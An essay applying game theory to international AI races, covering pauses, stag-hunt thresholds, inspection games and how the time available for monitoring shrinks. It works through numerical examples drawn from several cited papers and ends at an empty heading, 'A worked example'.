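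The method depends on seeing whether the other side has done its part. Schelling notes that this is often impossible, and that the parties may then have to base the bargain on something they can observe, even if it is not what they care about. Someone who bribes a voter in a secret ballot, for example, may have to pay according to who wins the election. Governments that cannot observe how careful a laboratory is might similarly have to settle for limits on its chips.

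The last payment is also a problem, because neither side has anything to lose afterwards by withholding it. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, studied what happens if the steps have no fixed end and cannot be undone. Each player chooses a level of cooperation that it can later raise but never lower. Disarmament is one of their examples, because complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed. A player can punish a cheat only by refusing to go further, since it cannot withdraw the cooperation it has already given. Full cooperation on the first day is therefore impossible, because there would be no further increase to withhold.

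In one of their examples, full cooperation is a level of 1 and the discount factor is 0.8. The best path that both players will follow starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5, then to about 0.56 and 0.59, and approaches 0.8 without reaching it. When payoffs change smoothly with the level of cooperation, the path always stops short of full cooperation, however patient the players are. Near full cooperation, one more joint step brings almost no benefit, but a player still gains appreciably by skipping their own share. The shortfall can still be small. At a cooperation level of 0.8, each player receives 96 per cent of the per-round payoff from full cooperation.

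An AI pause is different because a government can end it overnight. Its rival can then punish cheating by resuming development too, so the parties need not begin as cautiously as in Lockwood and Thomas's model. But they cannot undo the knowledge they gain by racing. The model better fits commitments such as dismantling chip factories. If rivals had to build up such commitments slowly, a short race might end before the commitments amounted to much. On the path above, cooperation is still below 0.6 after four rounds.

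Small steps protect the parties only while no single step is decisive. If each new model is a modest advance, a country that secretly takes one extra step gains little, and the others have time to respond. Close to a decisive system, one hidden step could win the race. The others would therefore have to detect violations and respond faster as such a system got closer, even if the agreement had worked well for years with slower checks.

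## Does the shared danger remove the temptation to build in secret?

Most of the calculations so far assume that a player does better by racing unnoticed. But the winner of the race might lose control of what it has built. If that danger is large enough, a player does worse by racing alone than under mutual pacing, and has no reason to build in secret even if nobody could catch it.

Katja Grace made this argument in Time in 2023. In a classic arms race somebody can always get ahead and win, she wrote, but in this one "the winner may be advanced AI itself". In *AI as a Trojan horse race* she imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Similarly, the fact that companies and governments are hurrying does not show that hurrying is good for them.

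### A threshold for the danger

The philosophy teacher Vaughn Papenhausen put the argument into a formula in August 2026, in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth W. Losing to a rival whose AI stays under control costs the same amount. If the winner loses control, which happens with probability p, everyone suffers a loss of D. (These letters have nothing to do with the ones in the RAND model.) If nobody builds, nothing happens and each side gets 0. A player that builds alone gets

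(1 − p)W − pD,

which is worse than 0 if p is greater than W/(W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, close to the figure Hunter Ash had in mind. It drops to 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Papenhausen considers nine a conservative ratio, since catastrophe means the permanent loss of human control and probably extinction. The RAND condition has the same form, since it requires the shared harm to exceed the gain from a head start.

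A reader of the essay objected that W might be enormous because the winner could use the whole universe's resources for its own ends. The reader added that an individual leader might live indefinitely, instead of dying of old age, if superintelligence came quickly. Papenhausen replied that few people in government think about life extension when they make these decisions, though the heads of AI companies might.

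The threshold is much higher in the running example. With Gan's numbers, a country does better by racing alone than by mutual pacing until the risk from a single racer passes 34 per cent (Gan assumes 20). This is because a pacing country would lose only 3 in a catastrophe (1 for its survival and 2 for its half of the control), which is one and a half times the 2 it would gain by seizing the other half. So Gan and Papenhausen disagree mainly about how bad catastrophe is compared with winning, which nobody has measured.

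### Suspicion can start a race by itself

Even above the threshold, each side has to believe that the other is pacing, and the essay calls verification and assurance "the hard part".

The following numbers are an illustration, not part of the essay. Let W be 1, the cost of losing the race 1 and D 9. If both sides build, each has an even chance of winning, and p is the same whether one side builds or both do. If the other side is pacing, a player loses 9p − (1 − p) by racing. If the other side is secretly building, a player gains 1 − p by racing too, because it swaps a certain defeat for an even chance and adds nothing to the danger. Racing is the better choice once the suspected chance of a secret build, s, satisfies

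s(1 − p) > (1 − s)(10p − 1).

| Chance that the winner loses control (p) | Loss from racing if the other paces | Gain from racing if the other builds | Suspicion above which racing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.90 | Any |
| 12% | 0.20 | 0.88 | 19% |
| 15% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 37% |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 56% |
| 50% | 4.00 | 0.50 | 89% |

Just above the threshold, then, mutual pacing is a fragile equilibrium, because suspicion of a secret project can lead a government to start its own. At a p of 12 per cent, a government that sees a one-in-five chance of a hidden project does best to start one too. It would also have reason to hide its project, since a rival that noticed would race as well.

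The essay correctly points out that the cost of losing has no effect on the 10 per cent threshold, so Ash's worry about losing to a secret build can never turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But a higher cost of losing does lower the level of suspicion needed to start a race. If losing were as bad as catastrophe, costing 9 instead of 1, that level would fall from 56 per cent to 20 per cent when p is 20 per cent.

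The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied this problem in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, which Roussel and colleagues cite for the same kind of game. Some states would keep to mutual restraint if they trusted the other side, while others would exploit it. Both kinds promise restraint, so a rival can't use the promise to tell them apart. Kydd's answer is the costly signal, a concession that a sincere state would be willing to make and a state planning to cheat would not. One of his examples is Mikhail Gorbachev, who made large cuts in Soviet forces at the end of the Cold War without waiting for the West to match them. A government could similarly shut down a large data centre while its rival watched. But a government with a hidden stock of chips could do the same and lose little, so the shutdown reassures only a rival that already thinks such a stock unlikely.

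Even imperfect inspections can also reassure a government. Suppose it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is building, and puts p at 12 per cent. If inspectors who would detect two-thirds of such projects find nothing, its estimate of that chance falls to about 18 per cent, just low enough for it to keep pacing. If p were 20 per cent, it would have kept pacing without the inspection.

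All of this assumes a second builder adds no danger. Papenhausen assumes the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's mistakes matter. Papenhausen concedes that if a loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, pacing might be best whatever the other side does.

With Gan's numbers, the second racer doubles the risk from 20 to 40 per cent, which can produce a different game. If a country values survival at 5 instead of 1, with everything else unchanged, racing alone is still slightly better than mutual pacing (6.4 against 6.1). But a country whose rival is racing now does better to keep pacing (3.8) than to race too (3.4). Game theorists call this game chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. Deterrence works badly in this game because the victim of a secret build would rather give way than retaliate.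 The temptation to race alone disappears only when survival is worth more than 8, twice the value of full control. With these numbers, caring more about survival never produces a stag hunt.

### Reasons to think racing is self-defeating

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumption that motivates a race also makes racing dangerous. A country has reason to race only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But a rival that expects this has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Losing control of a system that can defeat every army would be extremely dangerous, and the sudden jump in ability that a decisive advantage requires would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if control held, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman take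 no position on how likely loss of control is.

They conclude that verification "could be far from perfect" because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing. In their illustrative table, each side gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If a lone racer gets 2 and the other side gets 0, as the argument requires, a state should continue to show restraint until it is 89 per cent sure that the other is cheating.

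Whether a player should race depends on how much it loses by racing against a pacer compared with how much it gains by racing against a racer, not on the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing. In the table above, at a p of 12 per cent, mutual pacing is better than mutual racing by 1.08, but racing alone is worse than pacing by only 0.20, so a little suspicion that the other side will race is enough to make racing the better choice. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which suspicion leads a country to build. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds and a 20 per cent chance that China will build if it does not. If it regards Chinese dominance as being as bad as extinction, it builds.

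Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because haste adds to several dangers, including war, misuse and loss of control, and solving alignment would remove only one of these. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate. Rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres, and slightly better AI may not be decisive.

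They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but in their table it still never does worse than pacing. Racing and pacing have the same payoff if the other country paces, and racing gets 1 point more if the other country races, so even a slight suspicion that the other will race favors racing. Their argument seems stronger than the table, which they intend only as a ranking. They apply the added danger only when both countries race, but a country that races alone also risks losing control. If that risk lowered its payoff by even half a point, the game would be a stag hunt, because pacing would then be the better response to a country that paces.

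Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a country's choice affects its rival's. They decline to say whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race, because they think no opponent is certain to. In 2025 they saw little sign of a true race between governments, and warned that a country acting as if there were one could convince its rival to race.

In the moratorium model from Roussel and colleagues, one side can be ahead. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, a figure they base on expert surveys. A state that pauses avoids this risk and may still finish first, though less often, so their pause is closer to slow, careful development than to a full stop. They measure the harm from losing control, C, against a safe win worth 1.

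The paper's formulas give three outcomes for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about the technology. If C is below about 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, which the paper calls "Trust". Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that sprints is then less certain to win.

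A large lead creates a different problem, called "Subversion". Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both sides were equally careful. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the laggard races because it has no real chance of winning otherwise. The side that is behind may therefore be the greater threat to an agreement between unequal powers.

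### Why states might rush anyway

The most direct challenge comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, in which the finance scholar David Tan (2025) models two states deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes the prize if the system works, but both suffer if it goes wrong. In the notation above, with I as the cost of building the system, deploying first is worth (1 − p)W − pD − I, and waiting while the rival deploys is worth −pD. Because pD appears in both payoffs, it cancels when a state compares them. The state therefore deploys as soon as (1 − p)W exceeds I, however bad the catastrophe would be.

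With the earlier numbers and an I of 0.1, a state with a p of 20 per cent expects −1.1 from deploying and −1.8 from letting its rival deploy. It therefore deploys, although it would prefer that nobody did. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", which here runs from about 0.13 to 2.4. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the upper limit would rise to about 4.6 and the lower limit would not change, so a greater danger widens the region.

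Tan contrasts this with the RAND model, which he says describes the choice before a race has begun. In his own model, the race is under way and each state assumes the other will deploy. Racing is also the best response in the stag hunt to a rival that is certain to race, so the two models differ only in whether a state has reason to be so sure that its rival will.

The cancellation also requires the danger to be the same whichever state deploys. Tan drops this assumption in a second version, where each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a state puts the risk at 10 per cent if it deploys and 20 per cent if its rival does. With a D of 9, deploying first lowers its expected loss by 0.9, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The state would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. The more a state fears catastrophe, the stronger its reason to hurry, provided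 it also thinks it is more careful than its rival.

The case in which waiting reduces the danger gets less attention. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, but he compares leading and following at the same moment. If holding back would persuade the rival to spend another year on safety, the danger would fall and pD would no longer cancel.

Tan expects monitoring to help only for a while. While it shows that the rival is far from finished, the leader can be careful. Once it shows that the rival is close to finishing, the side that is behind may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. He therefore wants to pair monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. With the numbers above, the loser would have to receive about 49 per cent of the prize for the two states to wait as long as would be best for both.

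### What leaders have said about the risk

The beliefs of the people in charge determine which of these games describes the real race. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An earlier draft of Tan's paper, *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), cites estimates by Dario Amodei in 2023 and Elon Musk in 2024 that the chance of a catastrophic failure is about 20 per cent. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20 per cent in 2023. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also quotes, without dates, Sam Altman of OpenAI calling the risk "not zero" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calling it "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible".

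Governments have been vaguer about the danger. In November 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. Roussel and colleagues cite it, along with President Biden's executive order on AI safety from the month before, as evidence that states increasingly fear losing control. But Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" in a speech not long before August 2026, though Papenhausen admits he doesn't know what to make of it.

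An estimate of 20 per cent is well above the threshold if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. But a 2024 survey of AI researchers, which Tan's draft also cites, gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for outcomes as bad as extinction. At that level, catastrophe would have to be more than 19 times as bad as winning is good to remove the temptation to build. These figures are only rough guides to p, the chance of disaster if somebody builds in a race.

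A high estimate of the danger doesn't stop people from building either. Amodei and Musk both run companies that develop advanced AI. Tan sees this as evidence of the saviour premium, because Amodei, Musk and Altman have each justified their efforts partly by the danger of leaving the field to somebody worse, but suspicion would explain the same behaviour. Public statements of fear are therefore weak evidence that a leader would pace, and they give a rival government little reassurance.

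### The most confident project decides

The weakest part of the stag-hunt argument is its assumption that p is the same for every project. Each project forms its own estimate of p, partly from test results that no outsider has seen. Roussel and colleagues likewise treat the harm from losing control as an objective fact, and leave differing beliefs to future work.

Mutual pacing holds only if every project thinks the risk is higher than it would accept. If each of five projects independently has a 10 per cent chance of finding the risk acceptable, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will, and one is enough for a secret build. That project is also likely to be wrong about the risk. If the true risk is 20 per cent and estimates scatter around it, the project that goes ahead is the one that underestimated the danger most. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-authors call this the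 unilateralist's curse.

A few confident projects can also lead all the others to race. Suppose, with the payoffs from the suspicion table, that two rivals know only how estimates of p are distributed among projects like theirs. Twenty per cent put p below the 10 per cent threshold, 20 per cent put it at 12 per cent, 20 per cent at 15 per cent and 40 per cent at 20 per cent. The confident group races whatever the other side does. A project with an estimate of 12 per cent tolerates at most a 19 per cent chance that its rival is racing, and the confident group alone makes that chance 20 per cent, so it races too. The chance is now 40 per cent, which is more than a project at 15 per cent tolerates. Once those projects race, the chance rises to 60 per cent, above the most worried group's limit of 56 per cent. Every project then races, although four in five believe that racing against a pacer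 is a mistake. If the confident group made up 15 per cent instead of 20, the others could all keep pacing.

Progress in safety research can make this worse. Suppose a project comes to believe it has solved alignment and lowers its estimate of p to 2 per cent. With W at 1 and D at 9, building alone is now worth 0.80 to it, mutual pacing 0, mutual racing −0.18 and pacing while a rival builds −1.16. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, and would do so unless catastrophe were more than 49 times as bad as winning is good. Its rivals cannot tell from outside whether its confidence is justified, so they don't know whether they face defeat or catastrophe. Because the project no longer fears the danger enough to hold back, its rivals again depend on their chance of catching it building in secret.

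## How likely must detection be for a secret build not to pay?

Game theorists study this question with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks on a party that may gain by breaking the rules. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious studies in the early 1960s.

### The inspection game

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. Suppose, for illustration, that a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €1.50. If inspectors checked everybody, every passenger would buy a ticket and the checks would waste money. If inspectors then stopped checking, nobody would buy a ticket, and checks would be worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random. Inspectors check 5 per cent of passengers, so the expected fine equals the fare, and 2.5 per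 cent of passengers travel without a ticket, so the fines just cover the cost of checking.

The same reasoning applies to the running example. Suppose one country is pacing and can inspect the other by giving up 0.1 of its payoff. An inspection always finds a secret build in time for the inspecting country to start racing too. Each entry below gives the inspecting country's payoff first and the other country's second.

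| | The other paces | The other builds in secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | 2.4, 2.5 | 0.9, 1.0 |
| **Do not inspect** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |

Neither perfect compliance nor constant inspection is an equilibrium. A country that was sure its rival was complying would skip inspections to save their cost of 0.1, and the rival could then build unnoticed. If the country always inspected, the rival would comply, making the inspections pointless again. So each country has to keep the other indifferent between its two options. The inspecting country inspects 32 per cent of the time, because a builder gains 0.7 if it isn't inspected and loses 1.5 if it is. The other country builds 25 per cent of the time, because an inspection costs 0.1 and recovers 0.4 if it finds a secret build.

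Each country's behaviour therefore depends on the other's payoffs, so harsher penalties reduce how often one country inspects without changing how often its rival builds. If sanctions reduced a caught builder's payoff from 1.0 to 0, the inspection rate would fall to 22 per cent, but the rival would still build 25 per cent of the time. Reducing the cost of inspections from 0.1 to 0.04 would lower the building rate to 10 per cent.

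People do not follow this theory exactly. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) notes that the theory requires perfectly rational players who randomise to make their opponents indifferent. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites laboratory experiments in which higher penalties reduced inspection, as predicted, but offenders also responded to the penalties more than the theory allows. Tougher sanctions may therefore deter some cheating.

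### Committing to inspect

The inspecting country does much better if it can bind itself in advance. In the equilibrium above, it gets about 2.03. If it committed to inspecting just over 32 per cent of the time, its rival would do best to pace, and the inspecting country would get about 2.47. The inspection rate is practically the same in both cases, but with commitment the cheating stops. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), the inspector commits by using a "roulette wheel", or another random device whose odds the other side can verify, to decide when to inspect. Without such a device the promise is not credible, because an inspector who expects compliance would rather save money by not inspecting.

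A treaty can make the commitment by fixing the inspection budget. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, treat the budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, as set by international agreement, not chosen by the inspectors during the game. Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Inspector Leadership*, observe that inspected parties obey the rules in the vast majority of cases. That fits a committed inspector better than one who decides afresh each time, although many of those parties may never have wanted to cheat.

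The inspected party must also be unable to predict the inspections. In von Stengel's model, the inspected party can count the inspector's limited visits and, even against a committed inspector, complies only while visits remain. If a treaty allowed one visit in two years, for example, a visit in the first year would leave the second year free for cheating. Munich had a similar problem on its trains. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

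### Gan's agreement game

In Gan's model, the commitment is part of the agreement because both countries pay for monitoring in advance. The model covers a single review period during a pause, with one country six months ahead of the other.

The leader first proposes a monitoring rate, m, which is the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce against a country building in secret. If the follower refuses, both countries race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. If the follower accepts, each country loses 27 times m from its payoff and then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause or build in secret.

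A secret build becomes decisive after a response window of w months. If monitoring exposes the build before then, the other country can restart its own programme, which gives both countries 1.0, or keep waiting, which leaves it with 0.6. Restarting is better for it, so its threat to restart is credible. If monitoring doesn't expose the build in time, the builder gets 3.2.

The IAEA also works with deadlines of this kind. Avenhaus and Krieger describe its "conversion times", the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. These times range from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. In Avenhaus and Krieger's models of such deadlines, as in Gan's, an inspector who detects a violation too late has lost.

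With findings arriving at random at a rate of m per month, the chance that none arrives in w months is e^(−mw). A secret builder therefore expects

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × P.

Both countries have already paid for the monitoring, so its cost does not affect the choice. Pausing is worth R, which is at least as much as building in secret if

m ≥ ln[(T − P)/(R − P)]/w.

This is the lower bound on monitoring. With the running numbers, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan sets the window at 12 months at the start of the pause, so the countries need at least 0.383/12 = 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, a finding takes about 31 months on average, and the chance of getting one within the window is only 32 per cent.

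The inspection game gave the same figure because the builder again stands to gain 0.7 or lose 1.5. In the endlessly repeated game, a 5.2 per cent chance of detection per round was enough, because a caught builder lost the benefits of cooperation in every later round, whereas here it loses them only once.

There is also an upper bound, because each country will sign only if it expects to do better than in an open race. If k is the cost of one unit of monitoring, R − km must be at least P, so

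m ≤ (R − P)/k.

With k at 27, the upper bound is 1.5/27 = 0.056 findings per month. An agreement is possible only if the lower bound, the lowest rate that deters a secret build, is no higher than this. At the start of the pause, the lower bound is well below it. Monitoring at the lower bound reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing.

### Deterrence and prevention

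A 32 per cent chance of detection deters a country that calculates as Gan assumes. But a country that tried a secret build anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of success. To keep that chance below some level B, the countries would need at least ln(1/B)/w findings per month, which quickly becomes expensive as B falls.

| Chance that an attempted breakout succeeds | Findings per month needed | Cost to each country |
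|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.058 | 1.56 |
| 25% | 0.116 | 3.12 |
| 10% | 0.192 | 5.18 |

Each country gains only 1.5 from the agreement before paying for monitoring, so neither would pay even for a 50 per cent chance of stopping a breakout. To make a 10 per cent success rate affordable, monitoring would have to cost less than a third of what Gan assumes.

This matters if a government overestimates its chance of escaping notice or values winning more than its rivals suppose. If it thought a successful breakout was worth 5 instead of 3.2, for example, deterring it would take a 62.5 per cent chance of detection. An agreement designed to deter the average government therefore gives little protection against the most reckless one.

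### Why the time to respond shrinks

The response window at the start of the pause is the time a follower building in secret would need to catch up with the leader. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that a follower six months behind would need 12 months. Catching up takes this long because, in the model, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and the follower runs out of these ideas as the gap closes.

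During the pause neither country's AI improves, so the gap stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A secret project that starts later in the pause therefore closes the same gap in less time.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
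|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The chance of detecting a secret build within the window must stay at 32 per cent, but the monitors have less and less time to detect it. If the countries kept the monitoring rate at its initial level, the chance would fall to about 17 per cent by month 24, and a secret build would be worthwhile.

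The two countries could raise the detection rate, but at some point the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. The lowest rate that deters a secret build meets the highest rate worth paying for in month 18.9, when the window is down to 6.89 months. After that, monitoring could still deter a secret build, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. This is what Gan means by saying that agreements have a clock. The change would not be visible in the capability gap alone.

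Cooperation could last until month 18.9 of the planned 36-month pause, but that date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8. By then, so little of the pause would be left that the leader would restart before a secret build could overtake it. If monitoring cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible even on the first day. If the leader needed a month to restart after a finding, cooperation could last only until month 14.8.

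How long cooperation lasts also depends on how fast computing power grows. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would fail after month 10.9. If it stopped growing, the window would stay at 12 months and cooperation would no longer have a deadline. An agreement could try to stop the growth by limiting new chips as well as research, but this would require finding undeclared chips.

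Gan proposes that the countries could also gain time by agreeing to do equal amounts of safety research during the pause, and verifying it. In his simulation of a 36-month pause, this reduces the risk of catastrophe by about a third. When the game includes a similar reduction, pausing becomes more valuable, so each country is less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. Cooperation then lasts until month 25.5, rather than around month 18.9. But all of the extra time would be lost if verifying the research made monitoring 27 per cent more expensive.

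### Closely matched rivals

In Gan's model, an agreement is harder to reach when the rivals have equal computing power. A follower with as much computing power as the leader makes its own progress instead of depending on the leader's ideas, so its progress does not slow as it catches up. Starting six months behind, it needs only 4.4 months to close the gap. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, they could reach an agreement, but it would last only about five months.

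If Gan's countries are also equally capable, any secret progress puts the builder ahead at once. The window for cooperation then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, the countries can never agree. If it takes 12 months, they can cooperate until month 12.4.

However, unequal prospects do not necessarily help cooperation. If the leader would get 55 per cent of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and more from cheating, and cooperation ends in month 10.8. The safest partner in this model is a follower that is far behind in computing power but would still do well in an open race, which is an unlikely combination.

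### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

The payoffs and the monitoring cost are illustrative, and the results are sensitive to both. If strategic control were worth 8 instead of 4, the required chance of detection would rise from 32 to 50 per cent, and cooperation would end around month 11. If control were worth 3, cooperation could last until about month 30. The monitoring cost includes only resources, not the risk that inspectors learn military or commercial secrets.

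The risks of catastrophe in the game are also much lower than in the AI Futures Project scenario that the rest of the model is based on. When Gan uses the scenario's risks, an open race at the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather be overtaken than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After six months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the threat to be credible, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version of the scenario, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that it fails almost immediately. The window still shrinks under these changes, but month 18.9 should not be read as a forecast.

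Gan also assumes that every finding is true. If there were a 10 per cent chance of a false finding ending the agreement, whatever the countries did, each would gain 1.35 from cooperating instead of 1.5. Each would also spend less on monitoring, so cooperation would end around month 16. Real inspectors can often reduce either missed violations or false alarms by accepting more of the other. In a model by Avenhaus, an inspector who reacts to weaker evidence catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. The inspector's best policy is to announce the lowest false-alarm rate at which countries gain nothing by cheating, and keep to it.

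The assumption that being overtaken is decisive may matter more. In Gan's simulation, a follower that builds in secret from the first day overtakes the leader's frozen system. But once ahead, it has no more ideas to copy, and its own research is only about 13 per cent as fast as the leader's would be. Even if the leader waits the full 36 months to restart, it is still the first to build AI better than any human expert, in month 39.6. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower's secret build would fail. The model therefore applies to a race in which even a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps because the follower could use its better AI for an attack before the leader recovered.

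Even if all of these assumptions hold, the agreement does not guarantee cooperation, because mutual racing is still an equilibrium after both countries have signed and paid. If monitoring is set at the lowest rate that deters cheating, a country that pauses while its rival builds can expect a payoff of 0.73 at the start of the pause, but it would get 1.0 by building too. At that monitoring rate, a country that trusts its rival is indifferent between pausing and cheating, so any suspicion that the rival is building makes building in secret the better choice.

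With more monitoring, the agreement can survive some distrust. At a rate halfway between the two bounds, each country does best to pause unless it thinks the chance that the other is building is above 46 per cent. At the upper bound the figure is 64 per cent, but monitoring at that rate uses up everything the countries gain from the agreement. As the window shrinks, the two bounds move together, so worthwhile monitoring gives less and less protection against suspicion, and by month 18.9 it gives no protection.

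## How late can detection come?

In Gan's model, detection is too late if it comes after the response window has closed. But if a secret build gives its owner only a lead, the others can still punish the owner after a late discovery, and the prospect of punishment may deter secret building.

In the ordinary repeated game, discovery can come very late and still deter racing. Suppose, in the running example, that a player learns of its rival's racing only after n rounds. The defector will be punished anyway, so it does best to keep racing until it is discovered. It gets 3.2 a round until then and 1.0 a round afterwards, so pacing is at least as good if dⁿ is 0.32 or more. Discovery can therefore take up to ten rounds with a discount factor of 0.9 and up to 113 with 0.99, but only one with 0.5. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation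 Lags*, extended the folk theorem to news that arrives after a random delay. In one of their two settings, some news never arrives.

Those games leave out the head start that a cheat in an AI race would have built up by then.

### A race against safety knowledge

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which leads persist. Two firms each choose a development speed, from 0 (paused) to 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1 and does not depend on what the firms do.

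There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it exceeds that limit, both firms face a hazard, the rate of disaster per unit of time. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pacing therefore means developing at speed g, which keeps capability level with safety knowledge.

Each firm's profit is proportional to exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability). Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow if they advance together. Firms discount future profits at a rate r. They care about a disaster only because they would lose their profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would be more willing to pace.

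The hazard may rise as the leader gets further ahead of safety knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give endless racing the same value. They then compare endless racing by both firms with a pattern in which a firm that is behind catches up, a leader close enough to safety knowledge waits for it, and the two then pace together.

| Effective hazard | Which pattern can be an equilibrium |
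|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth firms get if both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is below it, a firm gains by racing even if its rival detects this at once and follows, so detection cannot help. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. If the hazard is above it, a leader would rather slow down for a while than keep running the risk, even if its rival never slows.

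Between the cutoffs, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that is level with safety knowledge has a small lead and considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If both then pace, they are safe permanently. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down is worth 0.3396 times the leader's current profit, while racing straight away is worth 0.3448 times. A leader that expects its rival to race therefore keeps racing too, even though slowing down would lose it only 1.5 per cent.

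### Models that a rival cannot see yet

The analysis so far assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately, but in practice AI companies have unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that a new model stays inside the company for a fixed time L. Until its release, the model earns nothing, creates no danger and is invisible to the rival.

Suppose both firms have been keeping to the safe pace, a fraction g of full speed, and one secretly switches to full speed. Its rival sees only models built before the switch for a time L. During that time the secret racer advances by L and the rival by gL, so the racer gains a lead of L(1 − g). The rival then notices and starts to race too, but it cannot go faster than full speed, so it never closes the gap. If the lag is six months and the safe pace is half of full speed, the lead is three months of full-speed work.

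The longest lag that still allows pacing depends on the hazard. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. Between the cutoffs, the threat of a race deters cheating as long as the lag is no longer than a maximum, L*. Above the upper cutoff, firms pace whatever the lag, because each would pace even if its rival never reacted.

However, racing together remains an equilibrium at every lag, even when the hazard is high. This is consistent with the table because the version with hidden models uses a weaker test, which checks only whether a firm would change its plan at the start, when the two are tied. A firm that slows down alone from a tie does not reduce the danger, because its rival still pushes just as far ahead of safety knowledge. Tan relies on the same cancellation. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement, by contrast, does add to the danger.

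### A worked example

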